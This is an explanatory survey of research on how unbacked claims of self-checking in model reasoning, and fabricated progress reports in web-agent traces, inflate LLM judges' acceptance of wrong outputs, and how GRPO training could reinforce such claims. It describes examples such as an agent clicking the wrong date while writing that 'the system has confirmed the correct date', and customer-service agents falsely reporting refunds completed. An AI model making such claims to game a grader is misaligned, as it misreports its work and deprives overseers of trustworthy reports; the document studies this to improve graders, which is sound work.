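# Claimed Self-Checks in AI Reasoning and Their Effect on Automated Graders

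## What a claimed check is and how a grader turns it into a score

Language models usually write out their working before answering a problem. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It often includes claims that the model has checked something, such as "I verified this" or "double-checking confirms the result". Other language models then grade the output, either to compare systems or to train the original model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the grader reads these claims, they can affect the score whether or not the check happened. If they raise it, training may make the claims more common without improving the answers.

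Suppose a model has to solve $4x - 6 = 18$ and writes this:

> Subtract 6 from both sides to get 4x = 12, so x = 3. Substituting back confirms the answer.

The correct answer is 6, and the model should have added 6 to both sides. Substituting 3 back gives $4 \cdot 3 - 6 = 6$, not 18, so the check mentioned in the last sentence would have exposed the mistake. But the trace contains no substitution, only a result followed by a claim that it passed.

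A claimed check is a statement like that one: it reports that something was verified, tested or confirmed. A performed check is work that could have exposed an error, such as a recomputation, a substitution or a test run. Either can occur without the other, and the same equation gives an example of each combination:

| | Claimed | Not claimed |
|---|---|---|
| **Performed** | "x = 6. Since 4·6 − 6 = 18, substituting back confirms the answer." | "x = 6. 4·6 − 6 = 18." |
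| **Not performed** | "x = 3. Substituting back confirms the answer." | "x = 3." |

An unbacked claim is a claimed check with no performed check behind it, as in the wrong solution above.

Whether a piece of work counts as a performed check depends on which errors it is meant to catch. If the model had written "18 − 6 is 12, yes", it would have redone some arithmetic, which could have caught an arithmetic slip but not a mistaken decision to subtract. A model might also carry out a substitution internally and write nothing down. A grader that reads text cannot distinguish a check that leaves nothing on the page or in a log from no check at all.

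The quantity at issue is the change in score when someone adds a claim to an output and no check took place. Write $x$ for an output without a check, $x + c$ for the same output with the claim appended, and $s$ for the grader's score. Then the quantity is

$$\Delta = s(x + c) - s(x).$$

To measure how a sentence like "I verified this" affects the score, everything else in the output has to stay fixed. Comparing traces where a model happened to write the sentence with traces where it didn't would mix the sentence's effect with the effect of whatever led the model to write it. A model may well write it more often when the solution went smoothly. It also helps to measure how much the score changes when a real substitution accompanies the sentence, because a grader that gives the same bonus either way is rewarding only the claim that the work was done.

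### Rechecks in real traces

Models often check their work. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to four sets of mathematics problems from four reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and a 7B distillation of DeepSeek-R1). They split each trace into steps at its line breaks and had GPT-5 judge whether each step was reflective. To count, a step had to refer explicitly to the model's own reasoning. Reflective steps often made up nearly a third of all steps or more.

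GPT-5 then read each reflective step with the surrounding lines and sorted it by function. In a "rethink", the model changes strategy by dropping an approach, revising an assumption or trying another route. In a "recheck", it tests something already written by recomputing it, plugging values back in or trying cases, without introducing a new strategy. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up roughly 40% to 58% of the reflective steps, with larger shares on the easier problem sets.

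GPT-5 then labelled each recheck by whether it had revealed a mistake. Across the datasets, about 85% to 95% of rechecks had not; they confirmed the earlier result, and the solution continued as before. A human expert labelled 1,000 reflective steps by the same scheme and found 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones, so 89% of the rechecks were confirmatory. The expert's labels matched GPT-5's on 88.7% of all steps (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.81).

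A recheck that finds no error can still be a real check, so these numbers don't measure the share of rechecks that are empty. For example, $4 \cdot 6 - 6 = 18$ confirms a correct answer, and the same substitution would have caught $x = 3$. If a model's checks never missed an error and 10% of the results it rechecked were wrong, 90% of its rechecks would be confirmatory. Flawless checking would produce the observed range if between 5% and 15% of the rechecked results contained an error. The same range would also appear if most rechecks were empty and a few were real.

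The labels cannot separate these readings because they record the outcome of a recheck, not the work in it. Under the labelling instructions, any recheck that leaves the result unchanged counts as confirmatory, even if that result is wrong. One example listed for that class, "Double-checking confirms the previous conclusion", is a claimed check with no visible work. So an unknown proportion of the 85% to 95% consists of unbacked claims. The confirmatory share also seems to vary with the prompt and the problems. For a different part of the study, Long and colleagues built a pool of about 10,000 recheck episodes using other problems and instructions, and the ratio of unnecessary to necessary rechecks in that pool was only about 7 to 3.

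Stopping the rechecks gives better evidence on whether they do anything. Long and colleagues trained a small classifier to spot the sentence that opens a recheck, then inserted a line after it saying that the result needs no further checking and the solution should proceed. When they did this at every detected recheck, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for the DeepSeek distillation, and traces became 11% to 13% shorter. When they intervened only where similar rechecks had rarely corrected anything, two of the three models gained about half a point and the third lost about 0.9. The differences are small and some of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so the exact values deserve little weight. Still, the direction makes sense if most rechecks are expendable and a minority catch errors.

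Inserted lines that flatly asserted that the result was correct, or told the model to move on, stopped the checking more reliably than a mild "No need to check", after which the model often started checking again. An assertion with no work behind it can therefore change what the writing model does next, before any grader reads it.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) looked only at what happens after a model has produced its first candidate answer. It compared successive answers with a rule-based checker, so its result does not depend on how a model talks about checking. In eight models, over 90% of these later stretches either kept a correct answer or repeated the same wrong one, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%. The extra text raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Checks made in the middle of the reasoning look more useful.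 *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,260 traces automatically and found about 19 of these local checks per trace, compared with about 6 checks of the final answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the correction was more likely than the original to be right and to feed into a correct final answer.

Even a fully written-out check may have no influence on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers in the earlier part of a trace, left a correct self-verification step in place, and asked the model for its answer. In one example, the model gave the wrong answer despite the correct verification. They also measured how much each step changed the model's confidence in its final answer. By this measure, over 30% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on the MATH benchmark had almost no effect. Most of the low-effect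 steps they classified were intermediate calculations, but some were verification steps.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using readings of the internal layers of nine models. They counted the steps at which the internal reading and the written trace differed on whether the model had reached its answer. In 58% of these mismatches, the reading had already settled while the model kept writing text that looks like deliberation. They caution that those steps may do work that their reading does not detect. Neither study isolates claimed checks, but both make it harder to infer what a model relied on from how its trace looks, and a grader has little else to go on.

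### What each kind of grader receives and returns

Graders differ in what they read, and this settles a good deal about what a claim can do to them.

An outcome judge gives one verdict on the final result, whether or not it also reads the trace. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains several kinds of grader, including a simple outcome judge that receives a problem and a solution, followed by the question of whether the answer is correct, and outputs Yes or No. Many outcome judges are LLM judges, which are language models prompted or trained to grade another model's output.

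Some outcome judges work without a reference answer. The judge in Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) receives only a question and a proposed answer, and returns a score that Zhou converts to accept or reject. Such a judge has to solve the problem itself or go by how plausible the answer looks. A reference-free judge that reads the whole solution to the equation above would see the claim, but would have to do the substitution itself to find out that the claim is false.

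Grading should be easier with a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the usual arrangement in training. The judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer and returns YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. If the reference answer is 6 and the response gives 3, the judge only has to compare the two numbers, and a claim to have checked the answer by substitution should not affect the score. In practice, though, such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer at all.

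Preprocessing can matter as much as the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) passes its judges only the last boxed expression in a response, or the last 1,000 characters if there is no box. A check claimed in the model's trace therefore reaches the judge only if the model leaves out the box and the claim falls within those last 1,000 characters.

A rubric verifier is an LLM judge that decides whether a response meets each criterion on a written list. These decisions are often combined into a single reward. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models for medical reasoning, does this for each reasoning step. A judge gives a yes-or-no score for every rubric item that applies to the step, and the training procedure combines the scores into one number. Unbacked claims can affect this kind of score more directly than an outcome judge's score. To an outcome judge, the sentence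 "substituting back confirms the answer" is only a hint that the answer might be right. If a rubric includes an item like "the response checks its result", the same sentence appears to meet the criterion, and a verifier that does not look for the substitution itself will mark the item as met.

A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a trace. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes PRMs from outcome models, which give one reward for the whole response. The PRM in *ScalePRM* labels every step "correct" or "incorrect" and then gives a final verdict, and a variant writes a justification before each step's label. A PRM scores the claimed check as its own step. Strictly, "substituting back confirms the answer" is an incorrect step, since 3 fails the test, but it contains no calculation that could look wrong, so a PRM may score it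 well. How much an extra well-scored step raises the trace's score depends on the rule that combines the step scores.

For graders that accept or reject, the standard measure of this kind of failure is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faults in automatic verifiers, defines it as

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}.$$

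*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports 168 false positives for an LLM verifier on 500 answers, or 33.6%. That figure is a share of all 500 answers, whereas the FPR as used here is a share of the wrong answers only. If half of the answers had been wrong, the FPR would have been 67%.

For a judge that returns 1 or 0, the average of $\Delta$ over a set of wrong outputs with no checks in them is the judge's FPR with the claim attached minus its FPR without it. Adding the claim to correct outputs may raise their acceptance rate as well. If both rates rise by the same amount, the judge has become more lenient without becoming worse at telling right from wrong.

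How much damage a given FPR does depends on how many wrong answers there are. Zhou splits the share of outputs that a judge passes into two parts:

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{FPR},$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. A weak model therefore leaves the most room for the pass rate to rise on false positives alone. Zhou had Qwen3 models generate answers to school mathematics problems, judge them without a reference, and train on their own verdicts. The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 and the true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The models answered in a format that suppressed reasoning, so they had little room to claim checks, and the wrong answers won acceptance by looking right. The result carries over to unbacked claims only as a demonstration that a judge's false positives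 can grow under training while the number of correct answers does not.

### Why a grader might reasonably credit a claim

Giving credit for a claim is not foolish in itself. Suppose that 60% of a model's solutions are correct, and that a claimed check appears in 50% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones. (The numbers are invented.) Out of 100 solutions, 30 are correct and carry the claim, and 8 are wrong and carry it. The chance that a solution with a claim is correct is therefore

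$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.30}{0.38} \approx 79\%.$$

Without the claim it is $0.30 / 0.62$, or about 48%. A grader that cannot solve the problem itself makes fewer mistakes across the whole population if it uses this difference than if it ignores the claim. A grader trained on labelled solutions could learn to use the difference without anyone intending it. Such a grader will still accept some wrong solutions because of the claim, including the eight, and on those $\Delta$ is positive and the credit is undeserved.

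A claimed check earns credit only because it appears more often in correct solutions (50%) than in wrong ones (20%). Suppose that training then makes the model claim checks more often without changing how many problems it solves, so that the claim appears in 75% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. A solution with the claim now has a 65% chance of being correct. Once every solution carries the claim, that chance falls to 60%, the share of all the model's solutions that are correct. A grader that still gives solutions with the claim a 79% chance of being correct then overrates every solution it reads.

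Studies of rechecks don't establish how wide the gap is for real models. They suggest that real checking improves accuracy a little, which would give an honest report of checking some value, but they don't measure how often models report checks they didn't do. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-verified ten claims by agents in one multi-agent system that they had fixed something, and 40% of the code-level claims failed. Those claims were about fixes rather than checks, and ten claims from one system are weak evidence of rates elsewhere.

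A grader can also produce independent evidence instead of relying on the claimed check. In Zhou's experiments, the judge's FPR was still 0.719 when it was told to recompute the answer while looking at the proposed one. The FPR fell to 0.012 when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A judge that has already worked out that $x = 6$ can reject an answer of 3 even if the response claims to have checked it. This works only to the extent that the judge can solve the problem, and people often want LLM judges for tasks they may be unable to solve.

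### How training reinforces the claim

A claimed check can shift a grader's score, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as rewards to train the model that writes the solutions, called the policy. If the policy learns to earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader rather than by doing better work, this is called reward hacking.

Many of the studies on this subject train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the procedure samples a group of answers, grades them all, and compares every answer with the rest of its group. The comparison yields a number called the advantage. In the form that *OR Else* (2026) sets out, leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets

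$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Take a hard problem, again invented, on which all eight sampled answers are wrong. Two of them end with an unbacked claim. The judge accepts these two and rejects the other six, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

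$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433.$$

Each answer with a claim gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each of the others gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The policy shifts towards the two answers with the claim, although none of the eight solved the problem. If the judge had rejected all eight, every advantage would have been zero and the group would not have changed the policy.

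The exact figures depend on the type of standard deviation. The one above divides by 8, but Lyu and colleagues use the sample version, which divides by 7 and gives two accepted answers out of eight +1.62 each.

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage from the scores alone, regardless of why the answer scored well. If one of the six other answers had been correct and the judge had accepted it too, the correct answer and the two with unbacked claims would each have received an advantage of about +1.29. The advantage also applies to the whole answer, so in this group the faulty algebra before the claim is reinforced along with the claim. Over many prompts, though, the algebra varies while the closing sentence stays the same, so the policy will probably learn the closing sentence.

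For this to start, the policy must already write the claim occasionally, and the judge must accept it at least some of the time. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get exposure, the number of rewarded instances per training step. If a policy ends 2% of its 256 answers per step with a claim and the judge accepts half of them, the claim earns between two and three rewards per step. Their experiments used short strings in place of a solution, including bare statements of correctness, and they fine-tuned the policy beforehand to write these strings. They therefore did not measure the policy's own tendency to write "I verified this" at the end of a full solution.

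In their comparison of hard and easy problems, vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on hard problems early in training, and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted response was therefore worth an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones. The policy learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems. By the same reasoning, unbacked claims should be rewarded most on the problems the policy fails most often.

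Late in training, as more answers in a group carry the claim, the formula gives each of them a smaller gain and penalizes leaving the claim out more heavily. When the judge accepts seven of the eight answers, each of the seven gets only +0.38, and the one without a claim gets −2.65. When it accepts all eight, it gives full reward to a group of wrong answers. Because they all score the same, their advantages are zero, and the reward does nothing to remove the claim.

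## Agent reasoning rewritten to report success

A judge grading a written solution without a reference answer has little to go on except the text. When grading a web agent, a language model that operates a browser, the judge sees the agent's reasoning along with a list of its clicks and a series of screenshots, so it can compare what the agent wrote with what it did. This should make unsupported claims easier to catch. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming the Judge* by rewriting the reasoning and leaving everything else unchanged.

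In one task, the agent has to find a package deal at a hot spring resort in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, 2025, with breakfast and dinner. At the third step, the agent writes that it needs to select March 30 but clicks March 31, and the error carries through to the package it picks. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identifies the wrong date and returns failure. In the version with rewritten reasoning, the agent still clicks March 31, but the text beside the click states that it has selected March 30 and adds, "The system has confirmed the correct date." A later step describes both dates as "perfectly set", and the last step repeats that they are correct. The judge returns success for this version.

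The sentence about the system is an unsupported claim. The action list given to the judge still contained the click on March 31, so the judge could have refuted the claim without looking at any screenshots.

### How the experiment isolates the reasoning

Each step of an agent's run consists of an observation $o_i$ (such as a screenshot), a piece of reasoning $c_i$ and an action $a_i$. Khalifa and colleagues write a run of $K$ steps as $T = ((o_i, c_i, a_i))_{i=1}^K$ and compare it with

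$$\tilde{T} = ((o_i, \tilde{c}_i, a_i))_{i=1}^K,$$

in which another model has rewritten the reasoning. If the verdict differs between the two, the difference comes from the reasoning, apart from any randomness in the judge. This is the same kind of comparison as $\Delta$, except that the rewriter replaced the reasoning at every step instead of adding one claim.

The experiment uses 800 runs on 659 web tasks, including shopping, lodging, forms and information searches. AgentRewardBench, an existing collection of web-agent runs with human labels, supplied 300 of the runs. Khalifa and colleagues collected the other 500 with agents built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-405B. Claude Sonnet 4 did all the rewriting and could use only what had happened up to each step.

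Nine models then judged the runs: GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.1V-9B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Pixtral-12B. All accept images as well as text, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Each served as an outcome judge. It received the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the screenshots, but no reference answer, and labeled the whole run a success or failure.

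GPT-5 labeled the 500 new runs. One annotator checked 50 tasks, and GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all of them. But the scores of two other models on the same 50 tasks imply that only two or four of the runs were successes, so the check gives good evidence that GPT-5 labels failures correctly and hardly any that it labels successes correctly. GPT-5-mini's performance as a judge may also be overstated, because a closely related model wrote most of the labels. Wrong labels cannot produce the main effect, because if a judge changes its verdict on the same run after a rewrite, the text has influenced it whatever the true outcome was.

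### Flip rates and changes in FPR

The study reports two main measures. The judgment flip rate (JFR) is the share of correct failure verdicts that become success after the rewrite:

$$\text{JFR} = \Pr[J(\tilde{T}) = \text{success} \mid J(T) = \text{failure}],$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict. The other measure is the change in FPR, either in percentage points (the absolute change) or as a percentage of the original FPR (the relative change).

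GPT-4o's results for reasoning with invented progress show how absolute change, relative change and flip rate relate. The precision and recall figures that Khalifa and colleagues report imply that 440 of the 800 runs succeeded and 360 failed. With the original reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 105 of the 360 failed runs, a false positive rate (FPR) of 29.2%. With the invented progress, it accepted about 203, or 56.5%. This is an absolute increase of 27.3 points and a relative increase of 93.8%. The flip rate is 41.8%, because GPT-4o changed its verdict to success on about 107 of the 255 failed runs it had correctly rejected. It also changed a few verdicts from success to failure, so the net rise is about 98 runs.

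Relative increases in FPR can make a good judge look bad because its starting rate is low. One rewriting strategy raised o4-mini's FPR by 7.5 percentage points from 6.4%, a relative increase of 117%. Pixtral-12B's largest rise was 35.8 points from 41.9%, a relative increase of about 85%. The abstract's statement that rewriting can inflate FPR "by up to 90%" also refers to a relative change. Some of the paper's plots label an axis as FPR when the bars show the change in FPR. For example, GPT-5-mini's bar of 5.0 for invented progress means a rise from 7.8% to 12.8%.

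### Careful tone and invented progress

Khalifa and colleagues used five rewriting strategies, which differ in what the new text asserts:

| Strategy | What the rewritten reasoning asserts | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective Reasoning | Nothing new, but the agent sounds slow and careful | 15.9% |
| Environment Blaming | Slow pages or confusing layouts explain what the agent did | 20.0% |
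| Competence Boosting | Nothing new, but the agent sounds confident and in control | 21.1% |
| Task Reinterpretation | The actions suit a related or looser version of the task | 22.9% |
| Progress Fabrication | Steps succeeded, or the page changed, when this did not happen | 34.3% |

For claimed checks, the most useful comparison is between Reflective Reasoning and Progress Fabrication, the first and last rows. Reflective Reasoning raised FPR by an average of 3.2 points, ranging from −0.6 to 9.7 across judges. Progress Fabrication raised it by an average of 17.4 points, ranging from 5.0 for GPT-5-mini to 35.8 for Pixtral-12B. Out of 360 failed runs, an average judge would accept about 12 more when the agent sounds careful and about 63 more when it invents progress.

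The flip rates make the gap look smaller than this because they count only changes from failure to success. The average judge correctly rejected about 270 of the 360 failed runs at first. A flip rate of 15.9% would turn roughly 40 of those into successes, but the net rise under Reflective Reasoning was only about 12. Changes from success to failure must therefore have offset most of the flips. These numbers are approximate because the calculation multiplies averages across judges. Rewording the reasoning seems to change many verdicts in both directions, with little net effect.

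None of the five strategies is a neutral paraphrase, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from having Claude rewrite the text at all. Reflective Reasoning is a partial substitute, since the same model did the rewriting under instructions to add no facts. Compared with Reflective Reasoning, invented progress accounts for about 14 of the 17.4 points. But the instructions for Progress Fabrication also asked for confident narration, and Khalifa and colleagues report that style-only strategies such as Competence Boosting added between 5 and 10 points. Some of the 14 points therefore probably come from the confident tone, though the false statements themselves still have a substantial effect.

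### Where "I verified this" would fall

No condition in the experiment adds only a claimed check, so its likely effect has to be inferred. An unsupported "I verified this" resembles Progress Fabrication in that it reports an event that did not occur. Khalifa and colleagues mention explicit self-checks when they describe Reflective Reasoning, but their instructions for that strategy forbade any claim that the run did not support. Their sample rewrite opens with "Let me think this through step-by-step", which announces thinking but reports no result.

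How closely a claimed self-check resembles invented progress depends on what the claim covers. "I verified that the check-in date is March 30" can be true only if the date is March 30, so it contains the same falsehood as "I've selected March 30" and adds a reason to believe it. Sentence for sentence, it should raise the false positive rate about as much as invented progress does. A bare "I verified this" after the final answer names no requirement, and giving the answer already implied that the agent thought it was right. Its effect is probably closer to that of the careful tone.

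The amount of rewritten text also matters. In the Beppu example, the rewriter altered the reasoning throughout a 21-step run, and a single sentence at the end would presumably have less effect.

A screenshot can contradict a false statement about the page, but not an agent's claim that it rechecked its answer in its head. A judge that carefully compared every statement with the screenshots would therefore reject the false date but have no grounds for rejecting the mental check. The stronger judges were misled least by invented progress, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to better use of the visual evidence. That advantage may not extend to claims about the agent's own thinking.

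### How the judges went wrong

Khalifa and colleagues examined representative cases in which the judge had correctly ruled the task a failure but its verdict then changed to success, and found four recurring patterns. In the first, the judge accepts the agent's explanation over the evidence, as in the Beppu example.

In the second example, the judge implicitly changes what the task requires. The task asked for cruises through the Suez Canal in April and May 2025, with their durations. The agent clicked through several irrelevant pages and reported that it had found no information. Gemini 2.5 Flash first called this a failure and noted that the agent should have looked for a general list of cruises or destinations. The rewritten reasoning, which used Task Reinterpretation, ends with an "exhaustive review" after which the agent "can confirm" that the operator has no such routes. The judge then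 accepted the absence of cruises as a valid result. Of the published examples, this ending comes closest to a claimed check in the ordinary sense. The claim has some basis, since the agent did look at several pages, but it overstates how thorough the search was.

In the third pattern, the judge counts effort as completion. An agent had to summarize every viral-vector plasmid in a catalogue but stopped after four of what looked like eight to ten. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent blamed a shifting page layout and described its search as systematic, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed the attempt. In the fourth pattern, the judge accepts an excuse. An agent asked to find a hotel submitted a contact form instead. After the reasoning was rewritten to cite login problems and the website's limits, the judge treated the form as an adequate substitute.

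Only the first pattern is simply a failure to check a claim against the record. In the others, a judge could confirm that most of the statements were roughly true and still reach the wrong verdict, because the text had led it to accept less than the task required.

Poor reading of screenshots explains part of the problem. Khalifa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe each screenshot in words and gave GPT-4o the captions instead of the images. Invented progress then raised GPT-4o's FPR by 17.5 points, about a third less than the 27.3-point rise with screenshots. The flip rate fell from 41.8% to 32.7%.

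### Two live agents

Before the controlled experiment, Khalifa and colleagues ran a pilot in which the agents wrote their own reasoning. Two agents, both built on GPT-5-mini, attempted 50 web tasks. One had the standard instructions to report what happened at each step, while the other had instructions to use confident language and treat any problem as minor. Their true success rates were nearly equal. The confident agent's judged success rate exceeded its true rate by 19.6 points with GLM-4.1V as judge and by 22.9 points with GPT-4o.

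Both figures compare the confident agent with its own true performance, and a lenient judge overrates ordinary agents too. Take an agent that truly succeeds on 40% of its tasks (an invented figure). GPT-4o's error rates on the 800 original runs would give it a pass rate of

$$0.4 \times 0.916 + 0.6 \times 0.292 \approx 54\%,$$

which is 14 points too high without any special confidence in the reasoning. So the confident style accounts for only part of the 22.9 points. The pilot also let the instructions affect what the agents did, and this is why the main experiment holds the actions fixed. It does show that an agent can produce the inflating style itself, under a mild instruction that never asks it to lie.

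### Warnings, rubrics and repeated votes

The simplest remedy is to warn the judge. Khalifa and colleagues told the judge to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots, because the agent's thoughts might be incorrect or misleading. Under Progress Fabrication, this warning cut the rise in false positive rate from 7.5 points to about 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B.

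They also tried WebJudge, a rubric method in which the judge lists the task's key requirements and then checks the run against them. Its effect was less consistent. Across the 18 pairings of a judge with one of these two remedies, the rise in FPR became smaller in 16, by as much as 12.8 points, and larger in two, by 0.6 and 3.9 points. Several judges still had a rise of more than 10 points under either remedy. Under a rubric, the judge has to look at the check-in date, but it can still take that date from the agent's account.

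Khalifa and colleagues sampled several verdicts for each run and took the majority, which helped a little. The paper describes the results as percentage-point changes in the text and labels them as FPR in the plots, but the values fit neither description. For GPT-4o under Progress Fabrication, they start at nearly 93% with 4 votes, which matches its relative rise of 93.8% from a single verdict, and fall to about 84% with 32 votes. If these are relative rises, going from 4 to 32 votes reduced the rise from about 27 percentage points to about 24.5. Voting did more against Competence Boosting, where GPT-4o's relative rise fell from 23% to 15%. The limited benefit makes sense because a majority vote removes random errors but not errors that most of the votes share.

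Longer thinking had a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4's rise under Progress Fabrication shrank from about 36% to 22% as its thinking budget grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. These figures also appear to be relative changes. The gains against Competence Boosting faded at budgets beyond 8,000 tokens.

### The cost in recognizing real success

A stricter judge accepts fewer false claims but also fewer real successes. Khalifa and colleagues found that the stronger measures reduced the flip rate by up to 30% to 40% (relative), while recall (the true positive rate) fell by 10 to 20 points. They conclude that the measures mostly change how strict the judge is and do little to improve its ability to tell real progress from fake.

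A judge that can't see the agent's reasoning can't be misled by false statements in it, and some training set-ups hide the reasoning from the grader for this reason. But when the reasoning was removed from the original, unmanipulated runs, recall fell for all six judges tested, by between 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 13.6 for o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the judges had trouble interpreting the actions without the agent's explanation. A click on a numbered button, for instance, may mean little by itself.

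Whether the removal is worth it depends on the judge. The reported rates give these approximate counts for the two extremes:

| What the judge reads | o4-mini: successes accepted (of 440) | o4-mini: failures accepted (of 360) | GPT-4o: successes accepted (of 440) | GPT-4o: failures accepted (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 353 | 23 | 403 | 105 |
| Invented progress in every failed run | 353 | 50 | 403 | 203 |
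| No reasoning | 293 | 15 | 389 | 102 |

If every failed run contained invented progress, removing the reasoning would prevent about 101 false acceptances by GPT-4o but lose 14 correct ones. For o4-mini, it would prevent 35 false acceptances but lose 60 correct ones, so o4-mini would make fewer errors with the reasoning even then. If both kinds of error count equally, removing the reasoning leaves GPT-4o's total errors unchanged when about one in nine failed runs contains invented progress. Someone using the judge for training might give false acceptances more weight, since the policy can learn to produce them.

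Some of the lost recall may come from mislabeled runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes a 2026 review in which an expert found that eight of 30 runs labeled as successes in AgentRewardBench were failures. AgentRewardBench supplied more than a third of the 800 runs, so a judge that became stricter may have been right to reject some of the runs labeled as successes.

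In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) separates a judge's strictness from its ability to detect faults. He inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk, then compared how often the judge flagged the faulty runs and the clean runs they came from. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults of four types that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching clean runs equally often, so it had detected nothing. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of the 100 clean runs. A judge can therefore flag many runs without detecting faults, at least in a small artificial setting where each fault affects a single step.

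*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges in a more realistic setting, using recordings of people using a computer, which contain no agent reasoning. To create failures, it paired a recording with a closely related instruction that the recording did not satisfy. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 accepted 56.4% of the valid runs and rejected 80.7% of the failed ones when it received the whole recording at once. When it could search the recording with tools, it accepted 71.8% and rejected 90.0%. Qwen 3.6 27B mostly became stricter with tools. The share of failed runs it rejected rose from 61.5% to 65.4%, while the share of valid runs it accepted fell from 93.8% to 75.3%. Even with no agent reasoning to mislead them, these judges passed between 10% and 39% of the failed runs.

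### Tests with later judges

The closest later test of the same idea is in Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which studied customer-service agents that claim to have completed a task when the database shows otherwise. Advani took 50 failed runs in which the agent had honestly admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing message as a confident report of completion, leaving the rest of the run, including the tool calls, unchanged. For example, an agent that could not process a refund now tells the customer that the refund has gone through. Among 45 runs with explicit failure markers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as graders, each changed their verdict on 11, or 24%.

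This suggests that a false report can have an effect without running through the whole trace. With 45 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 39%. The rewrite also both added a claim of success and deleted an admission of failure, and the deletion alone could change a judge's verdict. Adding "I verified this" to a wrong answer deletes nothing, so the figure is probably too high for that case.

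Advani's larger comparison uses runs in which the agents wrote their own closing messages. He asked five judges to distinguish false reports of success from real successes and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included a checklist or the full task specification. Warning the judges about false claims of completion did not help either. Deleting the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.576 to 0.640, its best result. The message therefore misled that judge somewhat, but the judge still separated false successes from real ones poorly without it.

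In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, that could check runs by executing code, querying databases and inspecting files. The judges were given a false note attributed to a domain expert who had supposedly already reviewed the run, which may carry more authority than an agent's own claim. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. On four of the five datasets, it was more effective when it called a good run a failure than when it called a failed run a success, and only the second case corresponds to an agent's unbacked claim of success.

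Two of their variations are relevant to the agent's own claims. When they placed the note in the middle of the run, as if it were part of the agent's text, it had about half the effect. When they varied the wording for Sonnet 4.6, a statement that a particular error was present affected the judge far more than a request to check for it. A note that named a source but made no claim had no more effect than filler text of the same length. This fits the larger effect of invented progress compared with careful tone, since in both experiments most of the effect came from claims of fact.

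The judges in that study often checked and then disregarded what they found. Brown and colleagues had another model compare each changed verdict with the judge's run without the note. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and stated the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. In one case it confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the run. These two judges' verdicts changed more often when they investigated longer, although this may be because harder cases take longer to investigate.

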